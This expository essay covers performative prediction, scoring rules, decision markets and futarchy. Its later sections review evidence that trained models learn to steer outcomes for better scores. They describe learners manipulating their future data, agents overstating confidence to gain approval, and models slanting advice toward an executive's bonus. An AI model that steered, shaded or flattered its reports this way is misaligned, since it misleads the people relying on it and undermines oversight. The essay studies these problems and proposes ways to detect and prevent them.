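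Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the adviser choose at random among several models. They use no-regret online algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight for the outcomes that occurred. They prove that a uniform random choice among the models produced by any such algorithm is approximately stable, however strongly or abruptly the predictions affect the world. Earlier convergence results all restricted how predictions could influence the data. With the squared or logarithmic loss, the shortfall from exact stability is almost inversely proportional to the number of rounds.

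The Covid example shows that this kind of stability is much weaker than honesty. Suppose the forecaster refits to all the outcomes so far, instead of only the latest ones. Whenever the forecast is above 0.5, the true chance is 0.25 and the running average falls. Whenever it is 0.5 or lower, the true chance is 0.8 and the average rises. The forecasts therefore settle close to 0.5, with about 55% of them just above it and 45% at or just below it. The bad outcome happens half the time, so in hindsight no fixed forecast would have done better than 0.5. But every reader saw a forecast of about 0.5 when the true chance was either 0.25 or 0.8. Farina and Perdomo's result explains why retraining need not run out of control, but the authorities would learn very little from these forecasts.

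Oesterheld and colleagues use a more demanding definition of regret, which compares the adviser with an expert who knows the true probability given each published forecast. They show that, under some continuity conditions, average regret falls to zero if and only if average error does, although the forecasts may keep moving between fixed points. No adviser could bring average regret to zero in the Covid example, because every forecast there is wrong. A third definition would compare the adviser's score with the scores other forecasts would have received, given the outcomes those forecasts would have caused. An adviser that minimises this kind of regret learns to steer outcomes towards those that give it a better score.

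*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies strong influence in a setting where part of the outcome doesn't depend on the prediction. The company in the earlier oracle example is such a case, since it earns 4.2 plus 0.6 times the publicly forecast profit. Starting from a forecast of 6, retraining gives 7.8 and then 8.88. The steps are 1.8 and 1.08, and their ratio, 0.6, is the strength of the influence. Subtracting 0.6 × 6 from 7.8 leaves the independent part, 4.2. The fixed point is therefore 4.2/(1 − 0.6) = 10.5, and the forecaster can publish it immediately instead of approaching it step by step. Hardt proves that two steps are enough whenever the influence is linear and constant, given enough data to measure each step exactly. If the influence changes over time, the ratio of the steps no longer equals its strength.

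Hardt also considers an influence greater than 1. Suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes videos with high predictions. Without promotion, people would watch for 10 minutes, and each predicted minute adds 2 minutes of watch time. Starting from a prediction of 10 minutes, repeated retraining gives predictions of 30, 70 and 150, and the predictions keep growing. The only fixed point is −10 minutes, but watch time can't be negative.

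Adding a penalty for large predictions makes retraining converge. If the penalty is twice the square of the prediction, each new prediction is a third of the watch time the previous one produced. The predictions settle at 10 minutes, while people watch for 30. The platform can still rank its videos correctly, because every prediction is too low by the same factor. But the penalty would defeat the purpose of scoring an adviser. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a score with such a penalty is no longer proper, so it would reward false reports even about events the adviser can't influence.

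### Many small forecasters

A crowd of forecasters can remove most of the incentive to steer without any retraining. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a market whose published forecast is a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. Each trader receives an ordinary proper score, and only the average affects the outcome. A trader with weight w can move the truth by only w times as much as a single adviser could, so the limit on the error shrinks by the same factor. If the fixed point is 0.6, a is 0.5 and all the traders have equal weight, the equilibrium forecasts under the Brier score are:

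| Number of traders | Each trader's forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| 100 | 0.601 | 0.6005 |

This works without zero-sum scores, but it assumes that the traders act independently and know how the public will respond. A hundred copies of one model that expect to move together would have the influence of a single large trader. One trader with a large weight can also distort the published forecast while the small traders' own forecasts stay accurate. Readers might then follow the small traders instead, but that would shift influence to them, and their forecasts might no longer be accurate.

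### Refitting a separate forecast for each action

When a forecast influences the outcome only through a known set of actions, retraining can finish in one step. Boeken and colleagues prove this in Theorem 6 for models that give a separate forecast for each action, provided every action has some chance of being chosen and the model can represent the true probabilities. Suppose the Covid forecaster starts with arbitrary numbers, and the authorities sometimes intervene and sometimes don't. The first retraining gives the correct forecasts, 0.25 and 0.8, and retraining again changes nothing.

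If the loss is the divergence, the refitted forecasts are performatively optimal as well as stable. They are not always optimal under the plain Brier score, which still rewards steering the outcome.

The condition that every action has some chance of being chosen matters even when nobody is trying to steer. Suppose the hospital starts with forecasts of 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, perhaps because of a small early sample, and always gives the treatment with the higher forecast. All patients receive B, a quarter recover, and the refitted forecast for B is still 0.25. The hospital never gets results for A, so that forecast stays at 0.2 and patients keep getting the worse treatment.

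### Correct forecasts that do harm

A forecast can also be correct and still do harm. Suppose the hospital asks only whether a patient will recover. The doctor takes a forecast of 0.4 or more as a sign that the patient is strong enough for A, and otherwise gives B. The patient's chance of recovery is 0.5 with A and 0.25 with B, so either number would be correct if the adviser forecast it. Retraining keeps the adviser at whichever of the two forecasts it reaches first, and checking either against the results would show no error. If the adviser instead maximises its Brier score, it reports 0.25 because B's result is easier to predict, even though the patient is less likely to recover with B.

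Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, object to stability for a different reason. They show that the only stable model can have the highest loss of any available model, even when the influence is weak enough for retraining to converge to it. The same thing happens with the Brier score if the fixed point is 0.5 and a is 0.75. Retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5, which has an expected score of −0.25. Every other forecast scores better, and a forecast of 0 or 1 scores −0.125. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how predictions change the data and minimising the resulting loss directly.

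That advice makes sense if the loss is a real cost, such as a bank's losses on bad loans, but not if the score is only a device for getting honest answers from an adviser. In the example, an adviser that announces certainty is wrong by 0.125 but scores well because it has made the event more predictable. Minimising the loss directly would train the adviser to steer the outcome.

The harm to patients is a more serious objection, because stability does not prevent it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such an adviser only where there is only one fixed point and it is desirable. To check this, the principal must know how people will respond to each possible forecast, but in their model only the adviser knows that.

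The newspaper could ask its adviser to list every fixed point and then publish the one with the lowest chance of a run. But that choice is itself a decision based on the adviser's report, and the newspaper sees only what happens after the forecast it publishes. If the adviser had a reason to prefer the run, it could leave 0.1 and 0.6 off the list. The newspaper would publish 0.9, the forecast would be correct, and nobody would find out that 0.1 would have been correct too.

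## Whether conditional forecasts measure what an action causes

A forecast can be right about every action the principal takes and still be wrong about what the action causes. Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch a product. A launch succeeds with probability 0.8 in good market conditions and 0.2 in bad ones, and the two are equally likely. The company can see the conditions, but the adviser can't, and the company launches only in good ones. If the company asks how likely success is if it launches, the correct forecast is 0.8, because every launch takes place in good conditions. If the company launched in both good and bad conditions, the probability of success would be only 0.5.

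Causal modellers write the first number as P(success | launch) and the second as P(success | do(launch)), where "do" means somebody sets the action regardless of the circumstances. The numbers differ because market conditions affect both the decision and the result, which statisticians call confounding. A strictly proper score applied to the company's launches rewards the adviser for reporting 0.8.

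In the hospital example, confounding can reverse the treatments' ranking. Suppose treatment B is an operation, and half the patients are strong and half frail. A works for 80% of strong patients and 20% of frail ones, and B for 35% and 15%. The averages are 0.5 and 0.25, as before, and A is better for both groups. But doctors operate only on patients who look strong, and they don't record that impression. The adviser therefore sees A succeed 20% of the time and B 35% of the time, and honestly reports those rates. If the hospital then adopts the max rule, every patient gets B and the adviser lowers its forecast for B to 0.25. That is still above 0.2, so the hospital keeps choosing the worse treatment, as it did earlier after a misleading small sample.

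Hiding the forecast from some doctors wouldn't help here, because those doctors would still choose by how strong the patient looks.

Boeken and colleagues explicitly assume no confounding between the action and the outcome, which makes the conditional forecast equal to the causal effect. The decision-market theorems rely on a similar assumption, that the principal's choice depends on the reports and, at most, a random draw, but not on anything else the principal knows.

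Without this assumption, asking about each action separately does not guarantee that a correct forecast exists. Suppose the company launches in all conditions if the forecast for launching is at least 0.6, and otherwise only in good conditions. Any forecast of 0.6 or more makes the true success rate 0.5, and any lower forecast makes it 0.8.

### The futarchy dispute

Most of the argument about this problem concerns futarchy, Hanson's proposal for a government in which voters choose the goals and decision markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list "decision selection bias" as a problem. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), a blog post by Anders_H, gives a worked example in which the choice of president has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack, which is 2/7, but the risk conditional on victory differs between candidates.

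In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional markets can't be trusted to guide decisions. In one example, Tesla's board might compare a market on the share price if it fires Elon Musk with another on the price if it keeps him. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but have heard a rumour that the board's chair wants to ruin Musk. A firing would suggest that the rumour is true and that the chair may go on to damage Tesla. The price conditional on firing Musk could then be lower than the price conditional on keeping him, even though firing him would itself raise the share price.

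Letting the prices make the decision would stop the chair's motives from mattering, but Dynomight argues that the prices still may not measure what the action causes. Suppose you think a bent coin is equally likely to land heads 20% or 60% of the time, and a contract pays $1 for heads. The contract is worth 40 cents. If the seller first scans the coin and refunds your money unless heads has at least an even chance, the contract is worth 60 cents, because you get a refund whenever it is the 20% coin. A market that flips the coin only if the final price is above 50 cents works like a less reliable scanner. If other traders may know more than you do, a high final price is evidence that it is the 60% coin, so you should bid more than 40 cents.

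This can change the ranking too. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The market will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. If you expect somebody to find out which kind of coin B is, a bet on B is worth more to you than a bet on A. Either B always lands heads and you win, or its price collapses and you get your money back.

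Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can fix this if the market always refunds bets below some price. As in the earlier proof about two patients, a trader's expected return doesn't depend on their beliefs about how the coin would have landed in the refunded cases, so no formula can reward the trader for reporting those beliefs honestly.

The commenter So8res objected that the argument fails for the trader whose bid pushes an option into first place. That trader can't treat the high price as a sign that someone else has examined the coin. Prices for unlikely options may therefore be too high, but nobody should bid an option into first place without believing it is best. Dynomight accepted that the last bidder has a reason to bid honestly, but worried that traders would all wait until the last moment to bid.

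Both arguments are right, but they apply at different times. If the final prices are public and they alone determine the action, a trader who sees them learns nothing new from finding out which action was chosen. An earlier trader doesn't yet know the final prices and has to allow for the information they will contain.

A test on Manifold, a prediction-market site that runs mostly on play money, fits this account. A user named Bolton Bailey set up the two-coin market with a rule that everyone would learn the nature of coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Traders soon pushed B to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. Further markets on the two coins didn't remove the gap. The article describes the test as an edge case, since real decision makers rarely know the exact odds or schedule a full disclosure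 just before they choose.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that B's price was badly biased, and says this bias arises only when new information arrives after the market sets a price and before somebody decides. The prices were sound when Bailey's market closed, after the disclosure, but a principal who had acted on the prices two days earlier would have chosen the worse coin.

Dynomight then described a market where the bias lasts until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that everyone learns what B is. The market is therefore equally likely to close before or after the disclosure. If B leads beforehand, the fair price of a contract on B is

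0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.74.

The denominator is the chance that B is flipped, and the numerator is the chance that it is flipped and lands heads. B's forecast is therefore higher than A's 0.6, so B is chosen whenever the market closes early. Choosing B over A lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but B's forecast would still be higher, at 0.62, if its true chance of heads were 0.45.

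Hanson accepts this example as well and proposes a separate market just before each possible decision time, with the options of A, B or wait. That would work if the principal knows when it might have to decide. The two sides agree about the coins but disagree about how often real decisions resemble them. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson describes a case where speculators' best information favours firing a chief executive but the conditional prices favour keeping them, and then varies the correlations to argue that such reversals are rare. That result covers only the distributions Hanson drew, and the rate among real decisions depends on how much principals know that traders don't.

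### What the repairs cost

To compare the proposed repairs, suppose a launch costs the company 0.4 and a success is worth 1, so launching is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 0.4. Suppose also that only the company can see the market conditions.

| Arrangement | Forecast for launching | Average gain per decision |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its information private and launches only in good conditions | 0.8 | 0.20 |
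| The company decides one case in ten by coin toss and settles bets only on those | 0.5 | 0.185 |
| The company decides on prices alone | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| The company publishes the conditions before asking | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.20 |

Randomising gives the causal number, but only if the settlement rule also changes. Suppose the market flips the leading coin 95% of the time and the other coin 5%, and still refunds bets on the coin it doesn't flip. Before the disclosure, a contract on B is worth 0.96, because nearly all flips of B happen after good news. If the market pays out only when a random draw overrides the prices, the contract is worth 0.59. Dividing each payout by the chance of the action, as in the randomised decision markets described earlier, also gives 0.59. Dynomight's theorem doesn't apply to either method, because no price guarantees a refund.

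One of Hanson's versions rolls two dice and, if both show a one, tosses a coin to decide whether to change policy. Bets on the change would then take effect once in 72 decisions on average. A trader who pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60 would expect to gain about 0.14 cents, while 50 cents in a savings account at 4% earns half a cent in three months. Few people would bother to correct the price unless they could avoid tying up the full stake. The Manifold article raises the same difficulty for conditional bets in general.

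Hanson's less demanding suggestion is to reject, at random, 5% of the proposals that the principal would otherwise have accepted. In the company's case, 1,000 decisions would include 500 launches rejected because of bad conditions and 25 rejected at random. If bets on "no launch" settled on all 525, they would mostly reflect bad conditions. As a reader of Hanson's post pointed out, the bets have to be conditional on the rejection being random. The company could then compare the 25 with the 475 launches that went ahead to learn what launching achieves in good conditions, but it would not learn whether it was right to reject the other 500.

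If the company decides on prices alone, it removes the confounding but ignores its own knowledge. Hanson proposes letting insiders trade so that prices reflect this knowledge. A manager who sees good conditions would buy until the price reached 0.8, and the company would recover the full gain of 0.20. But a manager who can also influence the decision could place a bet and then push for the action that makes it pay off.

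Publishing the information first avoids this conflict and involves no loss in the table, so it looks like the best repair for a principal that can do it. The published information must include everything that will sway the decision, and a doctor may find it hard to put an impression of frailty into words. Publishing also doesn't supply missing results. If doctors record who looks strong, the adviser can give separate forecasts for strong patients, but it still has no results for strong patients who received A.

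The forecasting company FutureSearch reaches similar conclusions from experience with grantmaking. It treats a conditional forecast as causal only if a specific person is making the decision, that person supplies the context, and the decision is soon and hard to undo. Supplying the context amounts to publishing the decision-maker's information, and a prompt decision leaves little time for news to arrive after the forecast. The decision must be hard to undo because a forecast conditional on "we fund this and don't withdraw" would partly describe the projects that went well enough to keep. FutureSearch says it has no fully general solution.

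### Organisations that follow the price

The main users of binding decision markets are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which hold money and carry out decisions through software on a blockchain. Most of them run these markets on a platform called MetaDAO. Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy* explains that anyone can submit a proposal for a small fee. Traders deposit a dollar-backed currency and receive PASS and FAIL tokens, which they use to bet on the price of the organisation's token with and without the proposal. If that price is sufficiently higher in the PASS market than in the FAIL market, the proposal goes ahead.

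Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025) counted 62 decisions in nine DAOs between November 2023 and March 2025. From May 2024, traders made 10,318 trades worth $2.26 million, or about 246 trades and $54,000 per decision in that period. Sanctum, one of the DAOs, attracted 1,648 participants over four decisions, although some may have been hoping for free tokens. Other DAOs had few participants and kept their ordinary votes running alongside the markets.

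Trading on MetaDAO proposals then rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, while the number of projects launched on the platform rose from two to eight, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. In October 2025 the market approved a sale of MetaDAO's own tokens that raised $10 million. By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*.

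MetaDAO's decision markets earn very little. Of the $217,000 in fees MetaDAO has collected so far in the fourth quarter of 2026, only about $356 came from conditional markets, according to DefiLlama, a site that tracks crypto finance. Nearly all the rest came from ordinary token trading.

These organisations don't quite decide on prices alone. Blockworks, a crypto data and news company, reports that the markets govern all of MetaDAO's decisions, but also that any three of six keyholders can remove or cancel proposals. The PASS price is therefore the price for a proposal that the keyholders have let through. If traders count on the keyholders to stop frauds, that price will be too high for a proposal that nobody has checked. Keyholders who rely on the price instead of checking will then make the same mistake as the company that launches in bad conditions because it read 0.8.

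*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an essay on a forum for Ethereum researchers, argues that some such check is necessary. A proposer can sometimes raise the PASS price above the FAIL price without creating matching value for token holders. For example, someone who stands to receive $100,000 from the treasury could afford to lose $20,000 by overpaying for tokens in the PASS market. The essay concludes that a secure system can't yet be both open to every proposal and free of human reviewers.

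Manifold's users also tried a decision market at rock paper scissors, against a player called Tumbles. Tumbles committed to each move before the market opened. Traders then bet on whether the users would win the match if they played each option, and the users played the option with the highest odds. The users won 4–3. Random play would win a best-of-seven match half the time, so the result is almost no evidence about the method, as the newsletter more or less concedes.

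### How long a manipulated price lasts

Defenders of prediction markets often say that other traders will correct a manipulated price because they can profit from doing so. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 Manifold markets. They randomly assigned each market to receive a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

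Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Rasooly and Rozzi argue that traders learn from prices, so a moderate shift can change what they believe. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more activity, or a counterpart on another site that gave traders an independent estimate. A follow-up using a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. In a 1998 experiment on horse-race betting, the effect of random bets disappeared within about 20 minutes, but the experimenter had cancelled the bets after 12 minutes.

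A manipulator can move the price in a thin market at a small expected loss. Manifold's software holds a reserve of "yes" shares and a reserve of "no" shares, and sets prices so that each trade leaves the product of the two reserves unchanged. With 1,000 of each, the price of a "yes" share is 0.5. To raise it to 0.55, the manipulator spends about 106 units on 201 "yes" shares. If the true chance is 0.5, those shares are worth 100.5 units, so the manipulator expects to lose about 5 units.

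No decision depended on Rasooly and Rozzi's markets. A 5-point shift wouldn't have reversed the hospital's choice between 0.5 and 0.25, but it could reverse any choice between options less than 5 points apart. Causing that shift can even cost nothing if the market refunds bets on the rejected action. But a market that determines the decision may also attract more people with a reason to correct the price, and the experiment didn't measure how much difference that would make.

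### Accurate prices and good decisions

Sometimes a principal needs only accurate prices. When social scientists used a market to choose which experiments to repeat, the choice had no effect on whether a finding was true, so they didn't need a causal estimate.

A DAO needs to know what its proposal will change, but it can't learn this from the results of passed proposals. MetaDAO's token reached its record price of $10.84 in October 2025, the month the market approved the token sale. DefiLlama's later figures imply a price of about $1.93. The sale may have contributed to the fall, but the crypto market as a whole also lost a quarter of its value in the last three months of 2025 alone. Nobody can say what the token would have been worth without the sale, because the FAIL market closed without a result. Even if every PASS price turned out to be accurate, the difference between the PASS and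 FAIL prices would remain untested.

Rejecting some passing proposals at random would test whether conditional forecasts measure what an action causes, but slowly. Suppose that token prices typically vary by 50 percentage points over the period that matters, and that a good proposal adds 5. If a DAO randomly rejected 5% of passing proposals, it would need about 420 such rejections for the difference between the rejected and adopted proposals to be twice its standard error. That would take about 8,400 passing proposals. The platform produced 62 decisions of any kind in its first 16 months.

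## Whether trained models act on the incentive to steer

The theorems in earlier sections identify the report that scores best, but a trained model may never learn to give it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the score, and hidden if training wouldn't teach that behaviour, even to a very capable model with unlimited practice. A hospital that uses the Brier score and follows the forecasts creates an incentive for the adviser to get treatment B chosen. Whether that incentive stays hidden depends on how the developer trains the adviser.

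### How training can reach the incentive

If the developer trains the adviser on the records of past patients, the steering term in the earlier gradient formula is zero, because a new forecast can't change the treatment or the result in a record.

Reinforcement learning on new patients, whose doctors follow the forecasts, brings that term back. The adviser's reports vary somewhat at random, and training makes the higher-scoring ones, such as the lie about A, more common. The adviser doesn't need to understand the doctor for this to happen.

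Hudson lists four ways steering could arise even if nobody deliberately trains a model on its forecasts' effects. One is search, in which a model considers several possible forecasts, predicts what each would lead to, and gives the one with the best expected score. Developers could build this in, or the model could learn it.

Selection between models can also favor steering. Suppose a developer trains several versions on past records, tests each on a separate group of patients, and keeps the one with the best Brier score. If one version is honest and another happens to understate A, 48 patients per version are enough for the difference in their scores to be twice its standard error. Hospitals that buy the adviser with the best record apply the same pressure. Bengio and colleagues rule out such selection for their predictor, though developers may add outcomes from after release to the dataset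 for a later training run.

A model trained on historical data could also start to steer once people use it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's own forecasts never influenced its historical training data, so training doesn't teach it to take its influence into account. Training doesn't teach it to ignore that influence either, because the data contain no case where its forecast should have changed the outcome and didn't. Two models could therefore make the same forecasts for every past record and behave differently once people read their answers.

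Their example is a model that learns from old share prices and then advises traders. It might predict a fall, leading the traders to sell and so cause the fall. Everyone would prefer prices to rise, but each trader who believes the forecast is still better off selling. Having people reject forecasts of bad outcomes would not reliably solve the problem. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it would favour futures that are predictable and merely look good to the people reading the forecast.

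Hudson's remaining pathway is training by methods other than gradient descent. An evolutionary method, for example, might copy whichever models have the highest total scores, without separating accuracy from how easy the outcomes were to predict. Hudson doesn't estimate how likely any of the four pathways is, and the toy experiments on zero-sum scores don't test them, because Hudson added the steering gradient by hand.

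### The hidden-incentives experiments

Krueger and colleagues tested selection directly, using very simple tasks in which a learner could improve its score either by doing the task as intended or by changing the data it would later receive.

In the first task, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance on the next step. This false prediction adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and makes the next step easier. Ordinary gradient descent minimizes only the current error, so the later benefit should not affect what the learner learns.

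The second task is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward in the next round. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The experimenters set the learning algorithm to count only the current round's reward, so the agent should learn to defect.

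Ordinary training almost always produced the intended behaviour in both tasks. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same performance measure but added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often lowered their current score to get easier data later.

This sometimes happened even when the selection step used only one round. An agent that tends to cooperate has usually just cooperated, so its latest reward tends to be higher, and selection favours it. A similar correlation skewed the estimates in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and involves no selection between learners. In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

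Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's easier data went to another learner. This reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level of ordinary training, except in some small populations. Rotation didn't work well in their third experiment, a simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar articles, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed its readership faster. Above 60% accuracy, it changed the readership more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

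These experiments show that selection can lead a system to change its data even when doing so is not part of the stated objective. However, the learners were tiny, and the experimenters had given them an easy way to benefit from changing the data. The urn agents in Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, some of which learned to understate a forecast, are more like the hospital's adviser.

### Language models trained on real events

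Developers now train much larger models on real outcomes, but mostly on events that are already over. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, the researchers picked a random date when it was still open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. *Future-as-Label* generated 5,120 training questions from news articles. A separate language model, which never saw the forecasts, looked up the answers. The paper describes such outcomes as "independent of the model" and does not test feedback from deployed forecasts.

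In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search the web for its own evidence. They chose 2,113 Polymarket questions with at least $5,000 of trading and a market price between 0.10 and 0.90 at the forecast date, and filtered out information from after that date. On 265 new questions, the trained model had a Brier loss of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster on 1,028 Polymarket events, asking it about most of them on several dates. Their analysis of the training method assumes that the forecasts and the outcome are independent, given the evidence the model has found.

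That assumption is safe for all four systems because no forecast can change an event that has already happened. For the same reason, their results provide no evidence for or against steering.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by training models on events that haven't happened yet. Each day the system draws about 2,000 candidate questions from 72 websites and filters them down to 500, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model searches the web and gives its forecasts at 8 p.m. The next evening the system looks up the answers, calculates Brier scores and updates the model. It discards questions it can't yet resolve, which averaged 36% over five days. Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters generally improved over eight days of training.

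The outcomes feed back into the model, but FutureWorld only stores the forecasts until the answers arrive, and Han and colleagues don't describe anyone acting on them. Even if someone did act on a forecast of the temperature in Dallas, the temperature wouldn't change.

Even if someone did act on the forecasts, FutureWorld's training method might hide the incentive. FutureWorld uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) with four forecasts for each question, all scored on the same outcome, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Subtracting that average from a forecast's score gives three quarters of Hudson's zero-sum score, which is the forecast's own score minus the average of the other three.

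In the hospital, suppose one of four reports puts A at 0.2 and the other three are honest. The false report scores as well as the others if the doctor sees it and gives B, but worse if the doctor sees an honest report and gives A, so training favours honesty. That advantage disappears if the developer collects only one report and one outcome per patient, as would be natural with a deployed adviser. Subtracting a typical score for such patients doesn't restore it, because the adviser still gains when its report leads to an outcome that is easier to predict.

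### Exaggeration without influence

A researcher looking for steering might check whether forecasts move towards certainty, as the best-scoring forecasts often do when they influence the outcome. But training on past events can cause the same shift. Standard GRPO can do this because it divides each score by the spread of scores within its group. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and the model's forecasts are bunched around 0.6. Moving from 0.60 to 0.61 improves the Brier score by 0.008 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.012 if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread makes these changes about equal, so the more likely outcome gets too much weight.

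Under a formula from Ye and colleagues, the target for training in a large group would then be about 0.69 instead of 0.6. The target rises with the forecasts until it reaches 1. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports a similar pattern in forecasts that could not affect their outcomes. With standard GRPO, 39% of one model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 8% without the division.

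### Advice that models already shade

Lovén and colleagues provide the nearest test of whether a model distorts a forecast to influence a decision. Their agent needs approval before it acts. If its chance of approval rises one-for-one with its reported confidence, its best report under the Brier score overstates its confidence by half the ratio of the approval reward to the weight on accuracy. With an approval reward of 0.2 and a weight of 1, the overstatement is 0.1. An overstatement half as large takes roughly four times as many observations to detect.

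They tested their predictions in 540 configurations, generating several answers each time and keeping the one with the highest reward. All five hypotheses held, and held again with two more families of open models. This is good evidence that selecting answers by reward produces inflated reports when the reward includes approval. The experiments didn't test whether an accuracy score alone would do the same, because approval was part of the reward from the start.

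Models also slant advice when no score depends on the outcome. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), five of eight models recommended significantly larger investment cuts when the chief executive they reported to had a bonus at stake. The bonus made no difference to a similar decision that couldn't affect the bonus. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), six models could argue either side of a question almost equally well, but all six leaned towards their own opinion when a user asked for advice. So a researcher who finds a model slanting its advice still has to show that the score caused it.

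### How much influence a forecaster has

Most current forecasters answer questions about elections, prices and weather, which they barely affect. A sceptic can add that when influence is weak, training rewards steering very little. In the earlier example where the true probability moves by a quarter of any change in the forecast, the best lie improves the expected Brier score by only 0.00125. If lies and honest forecasts were scored on separate sets of events, each set would need about 79,000 forecasts for the difference in average score to be twice its standard error. Other flaws in training could easily outweigh such a small reward.

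People consult advisers to act on what they hear. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives the examples of economic forecasts that move prices and election forecasts that change turnout. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same kind of choice over five rounds while an AI system predicted what they would do. The system's method of prediction never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants moved towards its predictions.

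That experiment shows influence but not steering, because the system wasn't learning from its score. It still makes the sceptic's argument hard to extend from public events to personal advice. An adviser may have no effect on the weather but almost complete control over which treatment a patient receives. The lie about A takes 48 patients to show up in the scores, while the weakly influential forecast takes 79,000.

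### An experiment that could settle it

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a language model learns to skew its advice when it is trained only for accuracy on outcomes that the advice influences. A researcher could run one with simulated patients whose true chances are known. In one version, the doctor follows the model's forecasts, and the model receives one Brier score per patient, not divided by the spread of scores. In the control version, a second model trains on the same patients and treatments, but its forecasts don't affect treatment. The control is needed because, if nobody receives a treatment, the model's forecasts for it can be wrong for that reason alone.

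Steering should appear only where it raises the model's expected score. When treatments A and B have success chances of 0.5 and 0.25, a model that steers should understate A relative to B. With chances of 0.75 and 0.5 it should not, because the better treatment is then also the more predictable one. The researcher could also vary how often the doctor follows the forecasts rather than tossing a coin. For the first pair, dishonesty raises the expected score only if the doctor follows the forecasts more than about 24% of the time. General overconfidence or an opinion about the treatments wouldn't produce this pattern. If the two models' forecasts stayed alike even when the doctor always followed the advice, the sceptic would have a much stronger case.

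The test should include pairs such as 0.30 and 0.25, where a small lie changes the treatment. Otherwise the model might stay honest only because it never tried a lie large enough to change the treatment. If the argument about GRPO is right, scoring several forecasts on each patient's single outcome should make the shading disappear.

To test search and generalisation, a researcher could train a model only on past patients, then tell it in some cases that a doctor will follow its forecasts and in others that nobody will read them. If its first answers differed between the two cases in the direction that improves its score, training on live outcomes couldn't be the cause.

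## When the report influences its own label

In a simulation, the researcher knows which patients recovered. In a real hospital, each outcome has to be judged, and the cheapest option is often to have a language model label it from the discharge notes. If the notes contain the adviser's forecast, or if the doctor who wrote them had read it, the forecast can influence the label, as it could with the unblinded examiner described earlier.

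### Keeping a report away from its own grade

Della Penna describes a company that wants to move a production system and asks for bids on an online marketplace. Providers send free-form reports with claims about their skills, a plan, forecasts and references. The company could have one language model pick a provider, decide later whether the work had succeeded, explain the decision and set the payments. A persuasive report might then win a provider the job and also lead the model to judge poor work a success.

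Della Penna's alternative is called settlement factorization:

1. The company turns each report into an official record of its claims, sources and forecasts.
2. It chooses a provider and a plan, using all the reports, including the winner's.
3. It judges each provider on evidence produced without that provider's own report, such as hidden tests, execution logs, later audits or other providers' assessments.
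4. It writes an explanation from the recorded decision and its supporting evidence. The explanation can't change the decision or the payments.

The report has to influence the choice of provider, or there would be no point in asking for it, but it must not influence its own grade. Calling the language model twice doesn't prevent that if the second call's input includes the report, a summary by the same provider, or a marking scheme that the provider could influence.

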